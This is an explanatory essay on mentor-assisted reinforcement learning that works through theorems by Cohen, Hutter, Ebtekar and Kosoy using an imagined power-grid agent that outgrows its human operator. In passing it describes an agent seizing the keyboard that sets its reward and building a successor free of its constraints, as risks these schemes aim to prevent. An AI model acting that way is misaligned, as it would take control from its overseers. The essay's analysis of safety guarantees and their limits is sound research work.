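# When AI changes the world beyond what its human mentor understands

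## What deferring to a mentor means, and how a mentor can fall behind

In research on safe AI, a mentor is a person, or a program that people already trust, to whom an artificial agent can hand a decision. An agent is any system that repeatedly acts, observes what follows and collects reward, a number that scores how well things are going. When the agent is unsure, it defers to the mentor. The mentor picks the action, or shows which action they would pick, and the agent learns from the answer. Some papers call this querying, delegating or asking for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and takes over in tricky cases, and a backup driver in an autonomous car.

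Deferring to a mentor depends on the mentor knowing better than the agent when the agent asks. The mentor can lose that advantage if the agent changes its surroundings, or simply as time passes. The agent has a mentor in the first place because of a problem with learning by trial.

### Why trial and error fails when mistakes are permanent

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents and rewards, an agent mostly learns by trying actions and doing more of whatever earned a reward. The agent has to make mistakes to learn this way, so it must be able to survive them. A chess program, for example, can lose a million games while learning to play well.

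A small example, which researchers now call "Heaven or Hell", shows what happens otherwise. It goes back at least to Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, from 2000. An agent has two actions. One leads to a place where every later reward is 1, the other to a place where every later reward is 0, and the agent can't leave either place. There are two possible worlds, identical except that the actions are swapped, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. Over 100 rounds, an agent that picks the first action earns 100 in one world and 0 in the other, and picking the second action reverses these results. Tossing a coin gives 50 on average in both worlds, but the agent still earns 0 half the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent sees nothing before its first choice that distinguishes the worlds, and no later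 choice matters.

Hell in this example is a trap, a situation in which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. Traps are a serious problem for learning algorithms because exploring involves some random action. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with performance guarantees across broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

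Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a more general result about agents that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as any agent could from their current situation. Such an agent can never entirely give up on a course of action, because one more attempt might lead to near-perfect reward forever, so it keeps trying everything. If some sequence of actions has at least a chance ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Unless near-perfect reward forever really is attainable, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer bring about even its own destruction.

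Theorists have usually avoided the problem of mistakes that can't be undone by assuming that the environment has no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but not for a car or an operating theatre. Training in a simulator helps, but Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that no training covers everything, partly because the world keeps changing and an agent may later meet situations that were impossible during training.

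### What a mentor adds

Suppose the agent in the two-action example can ask a mentor one question, and the mentor picks the good action with probability q. On its own, the agent could reach heaven with probability at most 1/2. If it copies the mentor, it reaches heaven with probability q, so the mentor solves the problem when q = 1 but is no better than guessing when q = 1/2. Relying on a mentor therefore replaces an assumption about the environment with an assumption about a person. This is often worthwhile, because people know a great deal about which actions are fatal in their own line of work.

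Cohen and colleagues deliberately avoid the word "expert" because their results do not require a mentor who is anywhere near optimal. They do want a mentor who will not cause the disaster one is worried about, so the right mentor depends on the task. For example, a pilot could be the mentor for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

The human could instead watch the agent and veto anything dangerous. Plaut objects that constant supervision becomes unworkable as the number of systems grows, and that people may respond too slowly to check each action. Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Some ways of causing disaster are so complicated that a mentor would never happen upon them, but that same complexity may keep the mentor from recognising what is happening when an agent begins one. It can therefore be safer to rely on the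 mentor's own actions than on the mentor's ability to recognise danger.

### A power grid and its veteran operator

Suppose an AI agent runs a country's high-voltage grid, and its mentor is an operator with thirty years in the control room. When the agent is unsure, it asks her to decide.

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe a competition they ran on a simulated power grid with more than 70,000 discrete actions. Agents had to send an alarm to a simulated operator when they had little confidence in their next move. To reflect the operator's limited attention, the organisers set a budget for alarms. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget refilled at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An alarm in the last ten minutes before a blackout scored nothing, because no operator would have had time to study the problem.

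Control rooms have changed more slowly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a working control room, which offers operators several plans for relieving congestion and leaves them in full control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes AI agents that run simulation studies for grid companies, and it also requires human oversight.

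The imaginary agent goes further than any of these because it also rebuilds the grid. In its first year it only switches lines and shifts generation, on a network the veteran could draw from memory. Then it splits substations, adds batteries, and designs controllers to balance the grid second by second. By year eight the grid carries more power at lower cost, but a fault that once tripped a single line now sets off a reaction among forty controllers. During one such fault, the agent is unsure what to do and asks the veteran.

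### Policy, benchmark and regret

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. In more general theories, the rule can depend on the whole history so far. The veteran's policy is her habits and judgement taken together. A benchmark is the performance against which the agent's is compared, and regret is how far the agent falls short of it.

Suppose the grid earns one point for every day without lost supply. If the veteran would collect 97 points in 100 days, starting from the same grid on 1 January, and the agent collects 94, the agent's regret is 3, or 0.03 a day. Under a typical theorem in this field, both the average daily regret and the share of days on which the agent has to ask go to zero as the number of days grows.

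The agent's regret depends on where the comparison starts. Suppose the agent wrecks the grid beyond repair on the first day and collects nothing. Its regret is 97 if the veteran starts from the intact grid, but 0 if she starts from the wrecked one, where she could collect nothing either. Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defends the second, more lenient method, which counts the fatal choice in Heaven or Hell as one wrong decision rather than the loss of every later reward, because an agent should not be blamed too much for a choice it lacked the information to make. That seems a fair way to judge the agent's reasoning, but it is hopeless as a measure of safety. Plaut and colleagues object that it counts an agent that walks into hell as a success.

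### Three ways of falling behind

By year eight the veteran may be a worse mentor than she was in year one, because the agent now brings her situations that she can't judge well. We call this mentor obsolescence. It could have several different causes, which are easy to confuse.

The agent's own actions may have produced situations that the veteran has never met, which is agent-caused shift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. Their example is a recommender system whose choices alter users' tastes or drive some users away. An agent with a mentor will also later ask the mentor about the situations it has changed. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's reassuring point that a person avoids many disasters by never thinking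 of the steps that lead to them. That protects the veteran only on paths she would have taken herself, not once the agent has already brought the grid into a state she doesn't know.

The veteran herself may also have changed, even if the grid has not. Mentor drift is any change over time in how reliable a mentor is, including improvement, though decline is the worry. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Manual skill decays without use, and people retrieve knowledge well only if they retrieve it often, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may now be an inexperienced one. She is also out of touch with the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency also calls for more skill than usual.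 The theorems' mark of success is an agent that asks its mentor less and less, but such an agent also gives its mentor less and less practice.

The agent's work may also have outgrown what the veteran can follow, even if she and the grid have changed little. Suppose it proposes 300 switching steps over the next hour and asks whether to go ahead. She could run the grid for that hour in her own way, but she cannot tell whether this plan is sound. Bainbridge described this problem forty years ago. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person, weighing more dimensions by more exact criteria, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

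We can tell these apart by imagining the veteran back in charge of the year-one grid, alone. If agent-caused shift is the only problem, she runs it as well as ever. If she has drifted, she runs it worse. If the agent has merely outgrown her, she runs it well but still cannot assess the 300 steps. The remedies differ too. Time on a simulator can restore lost skill, but Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and a grid that no human designed seems likely to have many of them.

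In practice, all three would probably happen together. An agent that has rebuilt the grid rarely asks its mentor anything, its questions are hard when it does, and the mentor is out of practice at answering them.

### False guarantees and empty ones

A guarantee doesn't apply when one of its premises is false. Suppose a theorem assumes that the mentor never steps into a trap. In year eight the veteran opens a breaker, as she has done a hundred times before, but this time the new controllers' response causes a national blackout that burns out transformers nobody can replace. The theorem is still correct, but it no longer applies to this grid and this operator, so it puts no limit on the agent's regret.

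An empty guarantee is harder to notice. Its premises and conclusion hold, but the conclusion ensures little because the benchmark, the mentor's performance, has become poor. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) provides the clearest setting for this. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

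A mentor who avoids disaster with probability 0.9999 a round survives 100 rounds with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99. A mentor who avoids it with probability 0.99 a round survives 100 rounds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent that exactly matches its mentor has zero regret in both cases. Over 1,000 rounds, the first mentor survives with probability of about 0.90 and the second with probability of about 0.00004. An agent that causes a catastrophe in the first round then has a regret of only about 0.00004 against the second mentor, so a small regret bound does not rule out such an agent.

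Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor's own chance of survival goes to zero. They answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This advice is sound when the agent is installed but less useful years later, when a mentor who met the standard at the start may have stopped meeting it without anyone checking. They also point out that their bounds come with rates, so even with a mentor who will eventually cause a catastrophe, one can limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe.

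When a mentor declines, whether a guarantee becomes false or merely empty can depend on how "policy" is defined. Many guarantees assume a fixed mentor, meaning that the mentor's policy, or its quality, stays the same throughout. If a policy may depend only on the current situation, a mentor who answers the same question differently in year one and year eight has no single policy, and the assumption fails. If a policy may depend on the whole history, "careful for the first 2,000 days and careless afterwards" is a single, fixed policy. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about agents, noting that a single policy can act one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. Under this definition, the mentor's decline doesn't violate the assumption and the guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the agent does about as well as a mentor who is no longer much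 good.

Three questions apply to any arrangement that relies on a mentor, whether a theorem supports it or only a hospital's staffing plan. What does it assume about the mentor? What happens when that assumption fails? In that case, does the guarantee become false, or does it stay true but become too weak to be much use?

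## The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter

Cohen and Hutter assume almost nothing about the mentor. Their 2020 agent considers a countable list of policies the mentor might be following, and the mentor's real policy must be on it. The list can include every policy a computer could carry out, so the assumption rarely fails. The larger worry is that the guarantee becomes empty, because the assumption also allows a mentor who does nothing all day.

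The agent has a countable list of world-models. Each is a complete hypothesis about the agent's surroundings, which uses the history so far and the next action to give probabilities for the next observation and reward. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world is on this list. Beyond that, the world can contain traps, never reset and never return to the same situation. Handling such general worlds takes so much computation that the agent is only practical when its list of models is very simple.

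### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent starts with a prior weight for each world-model, which is the probability it gives that model before seeing any evidence. After each step, it calculates the posterior weights by multiplying each model's weight by the probability of what happened under that model, then rescaling the weights so that they add up to one.

The agent then adds models to a shortlist, starting with the most probable, until the shortlist holds more than a fraction β of the total weight. The designers choose β, between 0 and 1. For every policy, the agent calculates the expected reward under each shortlisted model, and the lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value. The agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and all values lie between 0 and 1.

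Suppose the grid agent is choosing between the switching it already knows and a set of new controllers.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of familiar switching | Value of new controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers work as designed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Controllers work slightly less well in winter | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Controllers react badly to one another in a fault | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
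| Controllers destroy the grid | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0 |

An ordinary agent that averages over all four models would install the controllers, because their average value is 0.81, against 0.79 for familiar switching. With β = 0.8, the shortlist holds only the top two models, and the pessimistic agent also installs the controllers, since their pessimistic value is 0.90, against 0.78 for familiar switching. With β = 0.95, the shortlist grows to three models. The controllers' pessimistic value drops to 0.10, against 0.75 for familiar switching, so the agent does not install them.

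### When the agent asks

A pessimistic agent would hardly explore on its own, so it relies on the mentor to try things. It keeps posterior weights over mentor-models, its hypotheses about the mentor's policy, and updates them only on steps when the mentor acts. At every step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world from now on. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own pessimistic value plus random positive noise.

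In the example with β = 0.95, the agent's pessimistic value is 0.75. Suppose the draw gives the veteran a value of 0.90, a gap of 0.15. The agent defers if the noise is smaller than this gap. Cohen and Hutter suggest noise spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the chance of deferring is 7.5%. The gap can't be larger than 1, so under this rule the chance never exceeds 50%.

The one exception is that the agent always defers when every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. This "zero condition" means that for each policy, some model on the shortlist predicts no reward ever again. To stop the condition from recurring forever, the designers must keep the actual rewards above some small positive number. The agent still considers zero reward possible but never receives it.

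### Matching the mentor, eventually

Two results describe performance, and both hold with probability 1. Under Corollary 6, any shortfall between the value of the agent's pessimistic policy and the value of the mentor's policy shrinks to zero as time goes on:

lim inf [V(pessimistic policy, from the current history) − V(mentor's policy, from the current history)] ≥ 0

Under Corollary 7, the probability of deferring also goes to zero. Roughly, if deferring kept looking better than acting alone under some plausible combination of mentor and world, the agent would keep deferring. It would then see where the mentor's choices led, and either learn to do as well or stop finding that combination plausible. Neither result gives a rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter point out that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

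The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the mentor averages 3/4. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time however high β is, so even extreme pessimism does not turn it into a copy of its mentor. An observer who counted its choices could eventually tell the two apart.

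### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result, Theorem 11, concerns events. An event E is any condition one can check against the history so far, including the action just chosen. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, says informally that a sufficiently pessimistic agent, trained with the help of a mentor who would never cause some novel event, would probably avoid causing it too. More exactly, there is a high probability that, over the agent's whole lifetime, either E never happens or the mentor chooses the action that first makes it happen. The result doesn't require anyone to define E or even think of it in advance.

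The proof relies on a model, μ_E, that matches the true world-model μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, c_E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays on the shortlist, so any action that triggers E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent prefers any other plan with a positive value, and if there is none, the zero condition applies and the agent defers.

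This could still go wrong if a run of misleading observations drove the weight of μ very low. The weight of μ_E would fall with it, and μ_E could drop off the shortlist. Doob's martingale inequality, a standard result about fair games, limits the danger. The chance that the weight of μ ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. This gives the theorem's bound, where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world:

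probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

Suppose w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 0.1, so that their product is 0.001. For 95% assurance, (1 − β)/0.001 can be at most 0.05, so β must be at least 0.99995. Even a β of 0.999 makes the bound zero, which gives no assurance.

Cohen and Hutter suggest improving these numbers by letting the mentor choose the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If this raised w(μ) to 0.5, then 1 − β could be as large as 0.0025, fifty times its previous limit. It would not change c_E, because experience in which the event doesn't happen cannot distinguish μ from μ_E. That ratio depends on how complicated the event is. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, an event that takes 20 extra bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a million. Even with w(μ) = 0.5, 1 − β would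 then have to be about one in 42 million. The same β can therefore give strong protection against simple events while the bound guarantees nothing about complicated ones.

The bound may require more pessimism than the agent needs in practice. In a post introducing the agent, Cohen imagines one with two hypotheses about its reward. The reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are, or only on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary agent that takes the keyboard hypothesis seriously might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses on its shortlist would not, because seizing it would upset the operators. Cohen expects a β much lower than the bound requires to be enough for this. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a similar worst case over the theories that remain plausible to bound the probability that an action does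 harm.

### A mentor who changes and a benchmark that falls

The theorems allow for a good deal of mentor drift. Policies here may depend on the whole history, so a veteran mentor whose attention fades over the years still has a single policy, and the theorems apply to her as long as that policy is on the agent's list.

Skill lost through lack of practice is harder to fit into the formal setup. The history lists actions, observations and rewards, but not whether the agent or the mentor chose each action. The veteran could therefore have had different amounts of practice under identical histories, so her behaviour would not be a function of the history alone. A version that recorded who chose each action would probably cover her, but somebody would have to redo the proofs.

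Corollary 6 has a more serious problem. It measures both the agent's value and the veteran's from the current history, which the agent has done much to shape by year eight. Suppose the veteran's policy was worth 0.97 on the year-one grid. On the year-eight grid it is worth 0.20, because she would soon cause a long blackout. Corollary 6 then ensures only that the agent's value in the long run is not much below 0.20, while her value stays near that figure. The agent may do far better, since it designed the grid, but Corollary 6 gives no reason to expect this. Some other schemes compare the agent with how the veteran would have done if she had run the grid on her own since 1 January, and that benchmark would not fall in this way.

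The agent maximises pessimistic reward without considering its lead over the veteran, so it is not trying to lower its benchmark. The benchmark falls as a side effect of ordinary improvements to the grid.

### Doubt brings in the mentor, whatever her skill

The agent may keep asking a mentor who has fallen behind. Its deferral rule takes some account of her ability, but it compares the agent's estimate of what she would earn with the agent's own worst case. Suppose the agent's best plan is worth 0.60 on average and 0.10 at worst, and the veteran's policy would earn 0.40 in the world it has drawn. The gap is 0.30, so the agent defers with probability 15%, although on average it expects its own plan to do better. Greater doubt lowers the worst case and makes deferring more likely, even if she has become no more capable. The agent's estimate of her may also be out of date, because it learns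 about her only when she acts, and it rarely asks.

Under the zero condition, the mentor's ability doesn't affect whether the agent defers. The agent defers because it can't rule out disaster under any plan of its own, and it would do so even if the mentor couldn't rule it out either.

This matters because Theorem 11 exempts the mentor's actions. Through steps that each have a precedent, the agent could bring the grid to a point where any available action might set off a national blackout. Every plan would then have a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent would defer to the veteran, who might open a breaker and black out the country. The theorem's conclusion would still hold, because the mentor chose the final action. Cohen and Hutter's warning applies here, because the veteran did not begin this sequence of actions and may not recognise where it leads.

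The tired mentor's single mistake also sets a precedent for blackouts, so from then on Theorem 11 no longer prevents the agent from causing one itself. Once engineers restore the grid and the agent earns reward again, it has evidence against the model in which reward stops forever after a blackout.

Corollary 12 has a similar weakness. It shows that the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would have exactly zero probability of taking in the same situation. If the veteran would press the wrong button once in a million times, the corollary allows the agent to press it every time. As she becomes more careless, there are fewer actions she would never take, so the corollary restrains the agent less.

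### Could the agent avoid outgrowing its mentor?

A good reply to all of this is that turning a grid the veteran understands into one she doesn't has also never happened before. Let E be the event that the agent takes an action after which she could no longer run the grid safely. If Theorem 11 covers E, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it, even though nobody has told the agent to care about what she understands. One of the models on its shortlist predicts that all reward ends when she stops understanding the grid, and years on a grid she understands provide no evidence against that model.

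Corollary 14 strengthens the reply. With the same probability as in Theorem 11, causing E isn't useful to the agent even as a step towards something else, because everything after E is worth nothing under the model in question. Respect for precedent would then limit how much shift the agent causes in the first place. The veteran could still judge the agent's questions, because the agent would never have left the range of grids she could handle.

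How far this works depends first on whether a computer can detect the event. Theorem 11 requires a program that can decide from the history whether E has happened, within limits on time and memory that match the agent's set of world-models. A program can easily check whether more than forty controllers are running, but whether the veteran could run the grid safely is harder to check, because it depends on what is in her head and on faults that haven't occurred yet. Cohen notes in the same post that taking an action that will eventually cause E is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it, but that it may be much harder to compute than E.

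The designers could allow more complex models, but then they would have to spread the prior weight over more models, and complicated events need a higher β anyway. Perhaps a world-model good enough to predict the control room would already contain a decent model of the veteran, so that "she has lost track" would take only a few extra bits to describe. This hope isn't absurd, but no theorem supports it.

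Change in small steps causes a different problem. Suppose the agent adds one controller a month. An extremely pessimistic agent would refuse the forty-first because it is unprecedented and simple to describe, but it would have refused the second too. For more moderate agents, Cohen and Hutter suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a 99% pessimistic agent should roughly act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real. After forty harmless controllers, such an agent may well be that sure the next one will be harmless too.

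If the veteran loses her understanding gradually between the thirtieth month and the fiftieth, no single month marks the loss. The reward doesn't reveal it either, because her understanding matters only in an emergency. Raising β makes the agent refuse more kinds of novelty, including harmless ones, but it can't target the kind that exceeds the veteran's understanding.

The agent's respect for precedent limits only the changes it makes itself, and other people can also change the grid. Suppose a contractor installs the controllers and the agent sees them in its next observation. Any action the agent takes now would complete a history without precedent. If the event is simple enough for β to cover, every plan has a pessimistic value of zero and the agent defers to its mentor, the veteran, who must then act on a grid that neither of them has seen before. If reward continues after her action,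 the agent no longer has that particular reason to defer and can carry on.

Pessimism also makes the agent less useful. Cohen concedes that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident of its safety, and that it might never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah adds in the Alignment Newsletter that it might end up always deferring to its mentor. Taken literally, this conflicts with Corollary 7, under which deferring tends to zero for any fixed β below 1. But the corollary doesn't bound how long this takes, so the agent could still defer for too long to be of much use to a grid company.

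*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later essay on the same approach, proposes pessimism about only certain questions. For example, designers could use a set of truths and lies to train an agent to assume the worst about whether it is lying, while weighing other risks in the ordinary way. In the grid example, the question could be whether the veteran could still cope if she took over now. Simulator exercises could supply examples of grids she can and can't run, but only for faults someone thought to simulate. This seems a more promising way to prevent mentor obsolescence than raising β for everything.

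The essay also argues that too much pessimism would be a graceful failure rather than a catastrophic one. This is plausible in year one, when the agent keeps asking and the veteran stays in practice by running the grid as she always has. In year eight, an agent that stops acting leaves her in charge of forty controllers, which is not a graceful failure. An agent therefore needs to be cautious from the beginning, while its mentor can still take over.

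### Golden Handcuffs

The main successor to the 2020 agent, from Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), is simpler. It drops the shortlist and changes the scale of rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models also allow a reward of −L, where L is a large number. An agent used to good rewards could therefore lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. The agent averages over all its world-models and yields to a mentor whenever the best value it can predict falls to −1 or lower. It also lets a mentor take over for a stretch of steps with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

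The new agent can have several mentors, and its guarantees include rates. Over T steps, its value falls more than a fixed margin below the best mentor's at a number of steps that grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is on the order of 10,000 for a million steps, ignoring constants. The safety result no longer depends on the prior weight of the true world. The agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor does as long as L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit in K therefore doubles the L required.

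The new bound also makes a single lapse by a mentor less harmful. The agent's own policy can cause the nth occurrence of an event only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L/2^(K + C). Suppose L is 1,000 times the minimum, so that the right side is 1,000. The left side is about 977 at n = 36 and about 1,019 at n = 37. The first 36 occurrences would therefore all have to happen while a mentor was in control, so a single mistake by the veteran would no longer free the agent to repeat it.

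The benchmark can still become poor, because Ebtekar and Cohen also compare values from the current history. Having several mentors helps if one drifts, since the agent has to keep up with whichever is best at the time. But safety requires every mentor to avoid the bad event, because the agent may yield to any of them. Adding a brilliant but careless mentor would therefore raise the benchmark and weaken the safety guarantee.

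The agent also still asks for help in new situations. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it defers to its mentor at any moment that a short enough program could identify as unlike everything before it. The mentor needs to know only one safe action, which could be to shut the agent down. In year one the veteran can do that and run the grid by hand, but by year eight it may be the most dangerous thing she could do.

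Ebtekar and Cohen recognise part of this problem. Their guarantee requires mentors who never cause the bad event "even as each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies", and they leave open how feasible that is. They also acknowledge that the agent blocks good novelty along with bad, including results that only superhuman performance could achieve. They suggest that stronger mentors might help if formal verification could show that those mentors were safe. On the grid, the proof would have to cover states that the agent had not yet created.

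Cohen and Hutter's last concern is that the agent might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor who can override the original could be powerless to stop. The forty controllers are much less capable than such a successor, but they pose a similar problem. The veteran can switch off the agent that designed them, but the controllers will keep reacting to faults and to one another every second.

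## Kosoy's delegating agent and the mentor who does not understand nuclear reactors

Kosoy assumes much more about the mentor than Cohen and Hutter do, and proves a stronger result. Their pessimistic agent only has to do about as well as its mentor would from the grid's current state. Kosoy's agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy anyone could have followed from the first day, so the benchmark doesn't fall when the agent changes the grid or the mentor declines. But the proof needs an assumption about what the mentor would do in every possible situation, and one bad habit in one situation is enough to violate that assumption.

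The scheme, delegative reinforcement learning, grew out of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the mentor knows both the environment and the reward and the agent knows neither. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, a forerunner of the 2019 paper, that mentor had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action. In the newer scheme, the agent sees its own rewards, and the mentor can be far less capable.

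### How the agent decides whether to act

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has a finite number of actions. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and each state has a reward between 0 and 1. At every step the agent either acts or delegates to the mentor, who chooses the action. After delegating, the agent sees what the mentor did and which state followed.

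The designers give the agent N hypotheses. Each one combines a full account of how the environment works with a full account of how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. One of these pairs must be true. The agent begins by giving them all equal probability, and then works as follows:

1. At the start of each block of T steps, it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and adopts the best policy under that hypothesis.
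2. Before each action, it checks the policy's choice against every hypothesis it still holds. If the mentor might take that action in that state under all of them, the agent goes ahead. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent delegates.
3. After each step, it updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold, η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when none does.

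The agent relies on the mentor never taking a dangerous action, so anything the mentor might do is safe, and the agent doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous. It also doesn't need to have seen the mentor take the same action in the same state, because a hypothesis covers all states, and the agent can use evidence from one state to determine what the mentor would do in another.

"Might" here means any probability above zero. Kosoy confirmed in an online discussion that the result puts no limit on the agent's chance of falling into a trap that the mentor enters once in a billion times, because the paper assumes that the mentor's chance is exactly zero. Kosoy added that the result would be easy to extend to a mentor who makes unsafe choices, provided they are much rarer than the mentor's optimal ones.

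Discarding hypotheses lets the agent act while a small chance remains that the action is unsafe. The agent might also discard the true hypothesis, but the chance of this is at most η × (N − 1). With ten hypotheses (N = 10) and a threshold of η = 0.001, that is 0.9%.

The agent gradually stops delegating because it learns from each delegation. It delegates when its hypotheses disagree about the mentor, so the mentor's choice helps the agent tell them apart. The agent starts with uncertainty of ln N, and each delegation reduces this on average by at least an amount proportional to ηε, where ε measures how often the mentor chooses well. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most on the order of ln N / (ηε).

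### What counts as a sane mentor

Kosoy calls a mentor ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

- The mentor never takes an action that loses long-term value, which means never entering a trap.
- The mentor takes some optimal action with probability greater than ε. "Optimal" means best for an agent that plans far enough ahead.

A mentor can meet this standard and still be bad at choosing actions. If all ten available actions are safe, a mentor who picks among them at random takes the best one a tenth of the time, and so is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would do no better than chance. Kosoy's agent learns from the mentor which actions are safe and works out for itself which one is best.

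With such a mentor, and a long enough planning horizon, the regret satisfies

regret < C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4)

Here γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. A is the number of actions, t reflects how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't specify. Regret ranges from 0 to 1, and the bound on it halves when the agent plans sixteen times further ahead.

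For any number K, a second bound limits the chance that the agent delegates more than K times:

chance ≤ C × {Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4) + (1/K) × [N⁶ × (ln N)³ × (1/ε + A)³ / (1 − γ)]^(1/4)}

The number of delegations therefore grows no faster than about the fourth root of the horizon. If the horizon is sixteen times as long, the limit on delegations doubles, so the average limit per step falls to an eighth.

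### The states that only the agent would create

The definition covers every state, including those the mentor would never encounter when working alone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* leaves out states that no policy could reach, but an agent that can build a grid can reach states containing one, so the definition still covers them.

The agent's check allows only steps that the mentor might take, but together those steps can produce a grid she would almost never build herself. Suppose that at each stage the veteran adds one more controller with probability 0.2, and otherwise removes them all and starts again. Her chance of adding forty in a row is 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. If forty controllers make the best grid, the agent can add them in forty steps, each of which passes the check. In practice, only the agent would ever create that grid, yet the theorem requires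 the veteran to be sane there too.

A smaller example shows what happens if she isn't. This grid has three states and two actions, "hold" and "switch".

| State | Daily reward | Result of holding | Result of switching | What the veteran does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old grid | 0.6 | Old grid | New grid | Holds 80% of the time, switches 20% |
| New grid | 0.9 | New grid | Dead grid | Always switches |
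| Dead grid | 0 | Dead grid | Dead grid | Always holds |

Let ε be 0.1. On the old grid, switching is optimal and the veteran does it often enough. Holding only delays the improvement, so it isn't a trap. On the dead grid, nothing she does matters, so every action is optimal. She is therefore sane in both states. On the new grid, however, the habit that worked on the old one leads her into a trap.

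The agent has two hypotheses, which agree about the old and dead grids. Under the first, holding keeps the new grid running, switching destroys it, and the veteran always holds. Under the second, switching keeps it running, holding destroys it, and the veteran always switches. The veteran is sane under both, as the theorem requires. In reality, the grid works as in the first hypothesis and the veteran behaves as in the second.

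On day one, switching is the best action under both hypotheses, and the veteran might switch under both, so the agent switches without asking. On day two it faces the new grid. It considers holding if it is following the first hypothesis and switching if it is following the second. In either case, the veteran would never take that action here under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The veteran switches, and the grid is dead from day three.

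The agent has just seen something that was impossible under both hypotheses, so its update involves dividing by zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, this could happen only if the agent had discarded the true hypothesis. Kosoy lets the algorithm do anything in that event, but by then its actions make no difference. Over 1,000 days, ignoring the discount, the agent earns 1.5 points, while the best policy would have earned 899.7.

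The grid would still have failed if the agent's list had included the true combination, because the agent would still have had a hypothesis under which the veteran never holds, and so would still have delegated. It followed its rules correctly and asked for help at the right moment. If it had tossed a coin on day two instead, it would at least have had an even chance of getting through the day.

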